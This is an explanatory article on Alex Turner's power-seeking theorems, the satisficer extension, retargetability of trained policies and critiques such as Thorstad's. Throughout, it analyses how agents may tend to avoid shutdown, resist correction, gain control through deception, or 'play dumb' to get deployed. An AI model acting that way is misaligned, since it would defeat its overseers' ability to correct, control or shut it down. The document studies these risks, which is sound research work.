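# Alex Turner's "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power" and its later reassessment

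## 2019 to mid-2021: why most goals favour keeping options open

"Satisficers Tend To Seek Power" is a 2021 post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. It builds on the power-seeking theorems, mathematical results about how often an agent does best by staying alive and keeping its options open. Turner and several co-authors first proved these theorems for agents that always choose the best option. The post extends them to satisficers, which settle for any option that is good enough, and to a range of other decision-makers. From 2022 on, Turner stood by the mathematics but came to think this line of research gave a misleading picture of how trained AI systems work.

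The work began at Oregon State University, where Turner was a doctoral student of Prasad Tadepalli. Introducing Turner on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) described the research as analysing AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. In a 2019 forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner credits the conjecture behind the theorems to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called it the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for so many final goals that very different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, having money and staying alive help both a person who hopes to travel and a person who hopes to found an orchestra.

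Sceptics thought the idea that AI would seek power projected human nature onto machines. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired a survival instinct or an impulse to dominate. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show that an agent can tend to seek power without either. They traced the tendency to the structure of the environment, assuming that the agent is good at getting what its goal rewards.

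### Agents, rewards and optimal policies

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen, including the maze, the remaining pellets, and the positions of the player and ghosts. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

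A reward function gives each state a number, its reward. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards usually count for less. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total of these discounted rewards. The optimal value of a state s, written V*(s, γ), is the expected total for an agent that starts from s and follows an optimal policy.

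Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually fix a reward function and look for a good policy. Turner and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Since V* measures how well an agent can do by one reward function, the average of V* over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is in general. They make two adjustments to that average. The agent has no control over the reward of the state where it already stands, so they subtract it. Totals also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale. The result, which they write in capitals, is

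POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward of the state itself and E is the average over whichever distribution of reward functions one has chosen.

Suppose state s is one step before k end states that the agent cannot leave, and every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every step from then on. After discounting, these rewards are worth γM + γ²M + … = γM/(1 − γ). The factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels everything except M, so POWER is the average value of M. The chance that all k rewards are below x is x^k, so the average is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. Each additional end state adds less, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

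In a comment on another forum post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a reader splits the average into one contribution for each possibility that is optimal under some reward function, weighted by how often it is optimal. With three end states, each is the best a third of the time and is worth 3/4 on average when it is. A new option leaves the old ones as good as they were and adds another chance that one of the available options scores high.

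The measure is calculated as if the agent always finds the best option, which can give odd results. For example, there is a policy under which any given person buys the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't call that power. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, there are five possible end states, but reaching two of them requires finding specific actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. With uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has learned to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five.

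### Counting goals instead of weighing them

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards used to calculate the average. If that distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. The early theorems avoided this by assuming that every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution, which is a strong assumption about what an agent might want. The version that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drops this assumption and counts variants of a goal instead.

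An agent choosing among a cherry, an apple and a banana might have a utility function that values the cherry at 10, the apple at 5 and the banana at 0. There are six ways to assign these three values to the fruits, and the six resulting utility functions make up the orbit of the original.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
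| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Banana |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Banana |

Two assignments make the cherry best, and four make the apple or the banana best. If the agent can get the cherry by going left, or its choice of the other two by going right, then going right is optimal for two-thirds of the orbit. This doesn't depend on the particular values 10, 5 and 0. For any utility function that ranks the cherry strictly first, swapping the cherry's value with the apple's puts the apple first, and swapping it with the banana's puts the banana first. Each function that favours the cherry therefore has two counterparts that favour going right, and swapping values cannot reverse this ratio because going left offers only one fruit.

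Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean something weaker than two-thirds. A comparison holds for most variants when, in every orbit, at least as many variants satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse. When this condition is met, no utility function, however carefully designed, has an orbit in which more variants satisfy the reverse. But the definition only counts goals, and Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be much likelier than others to end up in a real system.

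### What the 2021 paper proved

The fruit example works because {apple, banana} contains a copy of {cherry}. If the cherry is relabelled as an apple, the smaller set becomes part of the larger. The theorems require the same relation between sets of possible futures. Suppose swapping state labels turns everything the agent could do after one action into part of what it could do after another, and the two actions lead into separate parts of the environment. Then for most reward functions the second action is optimal at any discount rate, and it also leads to more POWER.

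For example, a robot can break an intact vase later but cannot restore a broken one, so Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. A forum commenter objected that swapping "broken" with "intact" turns every vase-preserving goal into a vase-breaking one, so there should be equally many of each. Turner replied that the claim concerns only the immediate choice, and many optimal policies may well break the vase eventually.

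Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have symmetry this exact. Their more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. The early steps don't affect this average, so only the pattern of states the agent settles into matters. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set, and the two sets don't overlap, average-optimal policies tend to settle into a pattern from the larger set. It follows that they tend not to settle in any one particular state. A robot in a room will usually not stay forever on a given floor tile, though it may well cross it. But an agent that enters a state with no exit must stay there. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state, so the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown where the agent can.

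The paper uses Pac-Man as its example. Turner and colleagues keep the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement, but remove the score. A ghost stands to the player's left. Going left leads to a permanent "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of resting patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to go left, including ones unrelated to eating pellets. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the scene to three outcomes, a ghost, an apple and a cherry, and gets the six-row table above with the ghost in place of the lone fruit.

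### The one-way street

The option with more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north keeps three resting places in reach and going northeast keeps only two of them, so north has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest northeast reaches the same place sooner. The two measures can differ because POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals with large gains can raise it, whereas the share of goals for which an option is optimal doesn't depend on the size of the gains.

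A commenter on the forum gave a starker example. A car starts at the top of a one-way street with five places to stop. It can stay where it is or move on to the next place, but it can never go back, and the last place amounts to being shut down. If each place's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the discount rate approaches 1, the formula for POWER gives these figures.

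| Car's position | Places still in reach | POWER | Share of goals for which rolling on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | none (no road left) |

Staying put always preserves the most POWER. At the first three positions, most goals make it optimal to give that POWER up.

Turner replied that the theorem about final resting places still holds for the street, since for four goals in five the car ends up somewhere other than the last place. The theorems linking POWER to optimality require two actions that lead to separate sets of resting places, but here the car can still reach every place after waiting that it could reach by rolling on. Death or shutdown meets the condition automatically, because a dead agent and a live one have no possible futures in common. Turner granted that the paper should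 have explained this more clearly. The commenter still had a point, because the title "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", taken literally, is false at three of the five positions on this street, and a reader needs the formal conditions to see why.

### Symmetry, real goals and optimality

Randomness can break the symmetry too. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, no policy reaches any particular final screen with certainty, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. The certain "game over" has no exact copy among the uncertain futures, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and hope for later results about sets that are almost copies. A little noise in the ghosts' movements seems unlikely to make survival useless for most goals, so the theorem's failure to apply here looks more like a gap in the proof than evidence against the tendency.

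A harder objection is that the result depends on what counts as a state. In any environment, if the state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, no two histories lead to the same state. The map of states becomes an evenly branching tree, and under independent rewards every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals over such states, and answered that the goals people might actually give an agent have far more structure than an arbitrary scoring of logs. This is plausible, but it also means that the argument cannot rest on counting goals alone, because someone must first decide which features of the world the goals are about.

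Real reward functions also differ from arbitrary ones because designers try to write good ones. They usually write them in terms of features such as distance or score, and many of the shuffled variants in an orbit cannot be expressed in those terms. Turner's partial answer was that a program that computes a harmless reward function needs only a short extra instruction to compute a shuffled version of it, so a bias towards simple reward functions cannot rule out the power-favouring ones. But the share this guarantees them is small, because it halves with each extra bit of program, and ten bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Turner thought the true share was much larger but had not proved it. In the abstract of the doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) nonetheless wrote that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems give no such probability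 without a further premise about which goals agents are likely to have.

These results also assume an optimal agent that fully observes an environment with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they had not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that optimal policies were useful to study. Turner defended studying them as a way to solve a simplified problem before the real one.

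## 2021: the argument extended to satisficers and other decision rules

In early summer 2021 Turner still took the power-seeking theorems to be about optimal choice. "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power", written later that year, bases them instead on the facts that a powerful agent can bring about more outcomes and that there are more ways to choose something from a large set than from a small one. On this view, the important property is retargetability, meaning that a change to the agent's utility function redirects its choice. Turner borrows the idea from Alex Flint, another writer on the forum. For example, changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different spot, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll into a different valley.

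An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might wreck the world. The post argues that asking it instead for any plan that yields at least a hundred may not be safe either, because most of the things an AI could bring about require it to gain a lot of power first. A plan drawn from all the good-enough ones will therefore probably require power too.

### Satisficers and copies

An agent chooses among outcome lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes (for example, an even chance of an apple or a banana). Turner's satisficer picks uniformly at random among the available lotteries whose expected utility is at least a threshold t.

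Let A be the set of lotteries the agent can bring about without gaining power, and B the set it can bring about by gaining power. B contains n copies of A if n relabellings of the outcomes each turn A into a different subset of B. Each relabelling must swap some pairs of outcomes, keep the rest fixed, and leave the other copies unchanged. In the fruit example, B = {apple, banana} contains two copies of A = {cherry}.

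Turner claims that p(B | u) is at least p(A | u) "for n-most" utility functions, where p(X | u) is the probability that an agent with utility function u chooses something from X. "For n-most" adds a factor of n to the earlier definition of "most". It means that in every orbit, at least n times as many utility functions have p(B | u) > p(A | u) as have p(B | u) < p(A | u).

The proof needs two conditions:

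1. Relabelling the options and the utility function together never lowers the probability of a choice. For a satisficer the probability stays the same, because a relabelled lottery has the same expected utility under the relabelled function. The relabelling must also leave the full menu of options unchanged.
2. The agent is never less likely to choose from a set than from a part of that set.

Suppose that u favours A, so that p(A | u) > p(B | u). Let φ be one of the swaps and φA the copy of A that it produces inside B. Then

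p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) ≥ p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) ≥ p(A | φu).

The first and fourth steps use the second condition. The second and last steps use the first condition and the fact that swapping twice restores the original labels. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that φu favours B. Each utility function that favours A therefore has n counterparts that favour B, one for each swap.

The count would fail if two utility functions shared a counterpart. This could happen only through two different swaps, because a single swap takes different functions to different counterparts. Suppose the first swap takes u to v and the second takes w to v, where u and w both favour A. Under v, the agent chooses from the second copy with probability at least p(A | w). Undoing the first swap does not change the second copy, so that probability is no lower under u. But the second copy is part of B,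 and u favours A over B, so p(A | u) > p(A | w). The same argument with u and w exchanged gives p(A | w) > p(A | u), a contradiction.

Turner and Tadepalli later proved a version that applies to any parameter with shuffled variants, not just a utility function. In one of their examples, an agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost in Pac-Man only if the number is 1.

### What "twice as likely" means

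With fruits worth 10, 5 and 0, a satisficer with a threshold of 7 accepts only the fruit worth 10, so it makes the same choice as an optimal agent. Of the six ways to assign these values to the apple, banana and cherry, four lead it to choose the apple or banana, and two lead it to choose the cherry.

At a threshold of 3, the fruit worth 5 is also acceptable, and the satisficer chooses between the two acceptable fruits with equal probability. In the two assignments where the cherry is worth 0, it always takes the apple or the banana. In the other four, the cherry is one of the two acceptable fruits, so the satisficer takes it half the time. It is therefore more likely to take the apple or banana than the cherry in two of the six assignments, and never less likely.

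Turner puts quotation marks around "twice as likely" when he writes that satisficers are twice as likely to choose from the larger set. The formal inequality compares the number of assignments that favour the larger set with the number that favour the smaller, and ignores ties. At the lower threshold, two of the six assignments strictly favour the apple or the banana and none favour the smaller set, so the inequality holds because two is at least twice zero. Turner and Tadepalli work through the same numbers but mistakenly write that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour the larger set, although their own figures show two wins and four ties. The inequality does imply that in at least two-thirds of any orbit, the larger set is at least as likely to be chosen as the smaller.

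"Twice as likely" is right if all six assignments get equal weight, because the average chance of an apple or a banana is then 2/3 at both thresholds, and the cherry's is 1/3. But nothing in the theorem supplies those equal weights.

### Why more options are not enough

Readers often shorten the argument to "more options win". Turner thinks this is fine for informal reasoning, but gives an example in replies to comments on the post where it fails. Set A contains one lottery, which gives outcome 1 for certain. Set B contains two lotteries. One gives a 30% chance of outcome 2 and a 70% chance of outcome 3, and the other reverses those percentages. B is larger, but relabelling outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A.

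Now assign the utilities 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes.

| Utility of outcome 1 | Best expected utility in B | Better set | Number of assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | A | 2 |
| 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | A | 2 |
| 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | B | 2 |

The smaller set is best in four of the six assignments, and a satisficer with a threshold of 8 makes the same choices. If the middle utility is 5 instead of 9, the larger set, B, is best in four. Without copies, which set is best more often depends on the utilities, and no result covers every orbit.

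It is also hard to say what the copies would be in the cases that worry people. The commenter who asked for this example could see how shutdown fits the pattern but not how manipulation or deception would. Turner suggested treating the world as many variables that an agent might set, such as what happens in the asteroid belt and what happens around Alpha Centauri. An agent in sole control could set each independently, while one that had to work with others could achieve fewer combinations. The low-control combinations should then have several copies among the high-control ones, and deception is one way to move from low control to high. Turner thought it should be possible to make this precise, but did not do so.

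### The rules covered

The two conditions hold for many decision rules besides satisficing. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility. A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction, say the best tenth, of a base distribution over plans. Turner's result covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform. The table gives each rule's chance of choosing the cherry, again with utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

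| Decision rule | Cherry worth 10 | Cherry worth 5 | Cherry worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Best of two random draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Uniform quantilizer, top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random choice of fruit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, because exactly one fruit has each value and the agent always takes one fruit. The cherry has each value in two of the six assignments, so its average chance is 1/3 under every rule. Even an agent that ignores its utility function and picks a fruit at random "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense, which is far from what most people would mean by the phrase.

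Turner claims that the result holds more generally, for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes agents that accept only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, and agents that toss a coin between two other rules. One forum reader could not find a proof of the general claim in the post, but Turner and Tadepalli supply one. A rule of this kind does not depend on how the options are labelled, so relabelling the options and the utility function together cannot change its choice. Turner applies this to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. If B contains n copies of A and most outcomes in B are bad, then for every way things could go right there are at least n ways they could go wrong. In one earlier toy example, n is 10^182. Turner concludes that agents based on expected utility are dangerous mainly because they are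 easy to direct at the wrong goal, and less because they maximise too hard.

### Random outcomes and random actions

Turner argues that choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Turner draws the distinction to answer a possible objection that the argument is too broad if it counts random choice as power-seeking, since a machine that acts at random is no threat.

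Suppose Pac-Man must make ten correct moves in a row to survive, with four directions to choose from each time. A player who moves at random will survive about once in a million games. But if the player picks a final screen at random and knows how to reach it, that screen will nearly always require those ten moves. Turner calls such a sequence a bottleneck. When most goals require the same few preparatory steps, random actions will rarely complete them.

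Turner's satisficer has modest standards but is highly competent, because it can carry out any available option. A planner with limited knowledge can choose only among the options it knows how to carry out. The theorem still applies to such a planner if the power-seeking options it knows about contain copies of the others it knows about, but a weak planner may not know of any power-seeking options that do.

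### Ways out

Turner lists several ways to avoid the result, each of which breaks one of its assumptions. Designers might know enough about the goals they will specify to rule out most of the power-seeking variants. Turner thought this risky, since much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing what a specified goal will lead to. The symmetries might not hold, though Turner expected approximate symmetry to be enough in practice. The theorems might not apply under a different mathematical description of the world, but Turner saw no reason why that would make agents safer. People could also study what a trained system has learned without letting it act, an approach called microscope AI.

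The most promising option is a decision rule with a built-in bias towards A. Turner's main example is imitation learning, which trains a system to copy a demonstrator's behaviour. This approach has no utility function to shuffle, and a system that copies ordinary human behaviour will mostly stay near what humans ordinarily do. But imitators are less flexible, since they may be unable to do things their demonstrators cannot. Turner was also reluctant to give up power-seeking altogether, because people will probably want capable agents that gain power on their behalf.

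Satisficing itself can have such a bias. People often picture a satisficer as an agent that considers its options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. If it always considers the cherry first, at a threshold of 3 it takes the cherry in four of the six assignments, the reverse of Turner's result. This agent violates the first condition because its choice depends on the order of the labels. The title "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power" is therefore true of satisficers as Turner defines them, but not of every agent that accepts a good-enough option.

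Quantilizers raise a similar issue. They are appealing because the base distribution can consist of mostly safe plans, such as those a human might try, and Turner proved nothing about base distributions of that kind. But in an addendum to the post, Turner points out that average safety may not be enough. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans in the part of the base distribution from which the quantilizer draws, 990 do nothing of interest, two are useful and safe, and eight are useful because they seize power. A single draw is dangerous less than 1% of the time. But designers who get a useless plan will probably draw again, and if they continue until something interesting happens, the chance of getting a dangerous plan rises to 80%. The distribution of plans that do something interesting therefore has to be safe.

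### From counting goals to predicting them

Like the earlier theorems, these results are based on an unweighted count of goals, including many that nobody would write down. A commenter on the post expected the basic argument to hold for most of the "natural" utility functions that people specify, but was unsure how far it would extend. Turner agreed that this was a limitation and had already listed it as one.

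In a follow-up, Turner let rewards depend only on features of a state and shuffled the weights on those features. In one small grid, going left leads only to triangles, while going right gives access to a circle and a star. If only the shape matters, at least two-thirds of the ways to shuffle the three weights favour going right. In another grid, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, −1) and going right leads to (1, 1). An agent with negative weights on both coordinates goes left, and swapping the two weights never changes that. The theorem doesn't establish which way agents tend to go in this grid. That depends on which weights designers are likely to choose.

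The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, centres a wider critique on the weighting problem. Thorstad offers two readings of "most". On the internal reading, the claim is about how a particular agent will behave, but an agent acts on the utility function it has, so the shuffled versions do not affect its choice. On the external reading, the claim is that the designers or the environment could easily have given the agent a shuffled function instead. This would matter, but it needs an argument, since designers do not choose goals by shuffling them. Two participants in a forum exchange, one of them Elstner, similarly agreed that Turner's theorems describe the results of selecting from an ensemble of agents, which is weaker than showing that a given agent will probably seek power.

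Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Half of the utility functions in the orbit favour robbery. Adding blackmail and murder as options, valued at −150 and −500, raises the share that favours a crime to three-quarters. Yet having more crimes available does not make the person more likely to have turned out a criminal.

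In the fruit example, suppose each of the two assignments that favour the cherry is k times as likely to arise as each of the other four. An optimal agent then takes the cherry with probability k/(k + 2), which is 1/3 when k is 1 and 90% when k is 18. If B contains n copies of the smaller set, k has to exceed n before the smaller set becomes the likelier choice. With an n like 10^182, that is hopeless only if each extra copy adds its own share of probability. A training method that reliably instils an aversion to harming people would exclude many bad goals at once, however many there are.

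Whether such methods exist is a question about training, and Thorstad offers little evidence on it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. A chat reply like this shows that a model can recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it acts. Thorstad has shown that the argument from counting goals needs a further premise about training, but not that the premise is false.

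Another of Thorstad's arguments replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for instance, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. This would give designers an easy safety measure, unless the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would see all these states as equivalent. In that case, counting states was already a poor way to predict an agent's behaviour.

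Thorstad aims these arguments at the theorems about optimal agents and expects many of them to carry over to later theorems. Dropping optimality does not answer them. A satisficer chooses using its own utility function and threshold, so shuffled versions of that function are as irrelevant to its choice as they are to a maximiser's. Dreamland is a bigger problem for satisficers than for maximisers, because the number of acceptable outcomes affects what a satisficer does. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among ten outcomes that meet its threshold, one of which is shutdown, so it shuts down one time in ten. If shutdown is replaced with 91 equally idle states that also meet the threshold, the same agent, with the same preferences, ends up idle 91 times in 100. A maximiser whose single favourite outcome is one of the other nine would behave the same way in both cases.

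Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown or keeping options open is very different from disempowering humanity. An agent might want to be well placed in order to save whales, for example. This objection applies equally to the satisficer post, where Turner has to add the assumption that most outcomes in B are bad. Thorstad also argues that people who find money useful still don't rob banks, because they value other things too. This is a weaker objection to the theorems than to informal versions of instrumental convergence, since a utility function over whole outcomes can already include fairness and the welfare of others.

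*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the underlying idea. It formalises power in several ways and shows that each kind is useful to some degree for a wide range of goals. But in many situations none of these notions of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents tend to favour power does not help predict what they will choose.

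## 2021 to 2022: applying the argument to trained policies

Developers do not usually write a decision rule into a modern AI system. They choose a reward function and a training method, and training produces a policy that may not follow any simple rule. Turner and colleagues had left the step from optimal to learned policies for future work. In the satisficer post, Turner attempts that step by treating the whole training process as the decision rule.

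Training involves chance, such as the random starting values of a neural network, so the same reward function can produce different policies. Turner therefore describes training as a function that maps a reward function to a probability distribution over policies. He asks whether swapping the rewards assigned to different outcomes changes which outcomes the trained policies pursue. For example, if developers reward a simulated robot for moving along the x-axis, training should produce a policy that does so. If they reward movement along the y-axis instead, the new policy should move along the y-axis about as reliably.

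### The training criterion

Let f(X | u) be the probability that training on the reward function u produces a policy that brings about something in X. As before, B contains n copies of A, made by the swaps φ₁ to φₙ. Turner's criterion is

f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢA | φᵢu)

for every swap and every u in some family of reward functions that includes all its own shuffled versions. If training on u leads to A with some probability, training on the relabelled reward must lead to the relabelled outcomes at least as often. Turner concludes that f(B | u) ≥ f(A | u) for n-most reward functions in the family.

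The proof takes only a few lines because the criterion is the first of the two conditions for decision rules, and every probability meets the second. The only difficulty is showing that a real training process satisfies the criterion. Turner expected many training processes to satisfy it, partly because the copy may be easier to reach than the original, and partly because only what happens during training matters. If an agent trains only on the first 50 steps of an episode, an asymmetry at step 51 cannot affect the policy.

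The post's criterion is slightly too weak to give the full factor of n, because it restricts only what happens to A. A swap aimed at one copy must also not make the other copies less likely. Turner and Tadepalli add this requirement in an appendix and give an example where two swaps work but only three of six variants favour B.

Turner stressed that researchers can test the criterion. They can train agents in a simulator on many relabelled rewards, though not on every possible one, and check whether behaviour follows the rewards. In the video game Minecraft, they might reward agents for ending up in different regions of the map. Weak training would leave the agents near their starting point whichever region was rewarded. Since most regions are far away, strong training should produce agents that quickly tame a horse or find another fast way to travel. Turner offers this as an illustration,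 because the theorems do not strictly cover Minecraft, where the agent sees only part of the world. If behaviour did not follow reasonable rewards, Turner would conclude that retargetable training was not producing instrumental convergence. A footnote makes an exception for the possibility that the policies were "playing dumb" so that people would deploy them.

### Three actions, then a trillion

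Turner verifies the criterion for one very small learner, which can go up for candy, right for chocolate or down for a hug. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value. Every estimate starts at −100, and after each trial the learner replaces the estimate for the action it took with the reward it received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. After 100 trials, training ends and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

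Suppose the hug gives a reward of 1 and the other outcomes give 0. The estimates are tied at first, so the agent misses the hug on the first trial with probability 2/3. After a miss, the action it took has an estimate of 0, well above −100, so the agent finds the hug only by exploring, with probability ε/2 on each trial. The chance that it never tries the rewarded action is (2/3)(1 − ε/2)^99, or about 0.4% when ε is 0.1. The learner treats all three actions alike, so moving the reward moves these probabilities with it, and the criterion holds exactly. If A is the hug and B is the candy and chocolate, two of the three places to put the reward favour B.

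Turner then makes the example fail by supposing a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split equally between candy and the hug. With 100 trials and ε = 0.1, the chance of ever finding chocolate is about two in a hundred billion. The table gives the probability that the trained agent chooses the hug.

| Outcome that pays 1 | Three actions | A trillion actions |
|---|---|---|
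| Hug | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Candy | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Chocolate | 0.2% | 50% |
| Average | 33.3% | 50% |

Swapping the hug with candy still works, but swapping it with chocolate fails. An agent rewarded for the hug nearly always learns to get it, while an agent rewarded for chocolate almost never learns to get chocolate. Because only one swap works, the guaranteed factor drops from two to one.

With unlimited trials, Q-learning would find the chocolate, and the theorems about optimal policies would apply. Turner acknowledges that for large networks the answer will depend on which behaviours they learn most readily, how hard each outcome is to reach, and whether the intermediate rewards that guide training help as much after relabelling. Outcomes that require power often take long, precise sequences of actions, so the swaps the argument depends on most are also the most likely to fail.

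### The general theorem

Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability broadly enough to cover both decision rules and training. A process that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single relabelling turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. In every orbit, at least as many parameters then favour B as favour A.

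A multiply retargetable process has n such relabellings, which must meet three conditions:

1. Each relabelling turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The relabelled parameters remain within the set under consideration.
3. Two different relabellings never turn parameters that favour A into the same parameter.

The proof uses the same counting argument as the one for satisficers. If N members of an orbit favour A, the relabellings turn them into nN different members that favour B. Turner and Tadepalli also used this result to prove a conjecture from the earlier work on optimal policies. It states that, given the right symmetries, an action that leads to 500 times as many options is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

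Their example of a process that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" agent, which chooses A whatever its parameter. But the definition only requires that whenever a parameter makes an agent favour A, changing the parameter can make it favour B. An agent that always chose B would satisfy this, because no parameter makes it favour A. Meeting the definition therefore does not show that an agent's goal has any influence on what it does.

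### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. The player has five first actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only down, and B the other four. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from A to B in four ways, so at least four times as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

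The same factor holds for a simple learner that tries the five actions over 100 trials and then sticks with the best one it has found. The chance that it finds the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, or 92% when ε is 0.1. This is the only learning algorithm in the paper for which Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability.

The tendency depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose every first action except down is fatal. If rewards are attached to actions, four-fifths of the ways to shuffle five different rewards lead the player to its death. If they are attached to later outcomes, most reward functions favour going down, because it leads to nearly all the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and also less useful in practice. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so it can't be used to determine which one describes a given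 training process.

Turner and Tadepalli mainly ask whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. They first consider an agent that maximises a reward attached to whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. Some screens require leaving the room, because they show other rooms or items found elsewhere. The guaranteed factor in favour of leaving is the number of these screens divided by the number of all other reachable screens, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli do not count the screens, but argue that over so many steps, far more of them require leaving than do not.

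Designers rarely score individual screens, so another version rewards the items the player carries at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays can finish with a key or nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. This gives three swaps, and Turner and Tadepalli derive a factor of three for an agent that maximises this reward.

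They did not train any agents. Their evidence about DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system for learning Atari games, is its published score of zero on this game. They infer that DQN never picked up the first key and so never received a reward for any item. If so, changing the weights on the items could not have changed what it learned. DQN would have stayed in the first room under every weighting, just as the stubborn agent always chooses A.

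Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. They argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the weights of the key and the sword will make it leave to get the sword. But their list of what the player could carry also includes the sword and a key together, which are worth more than a key alone when both weights are positive. An agent that could get both and maximised its reward would leave under every weighting. It would be retargetable only trivially, as an agent that always chose B is.

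Turner and Tadepalli write that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better than DQN, "seems highly retargetable". From this contrast they speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. They also speculate that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, they expect sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function.

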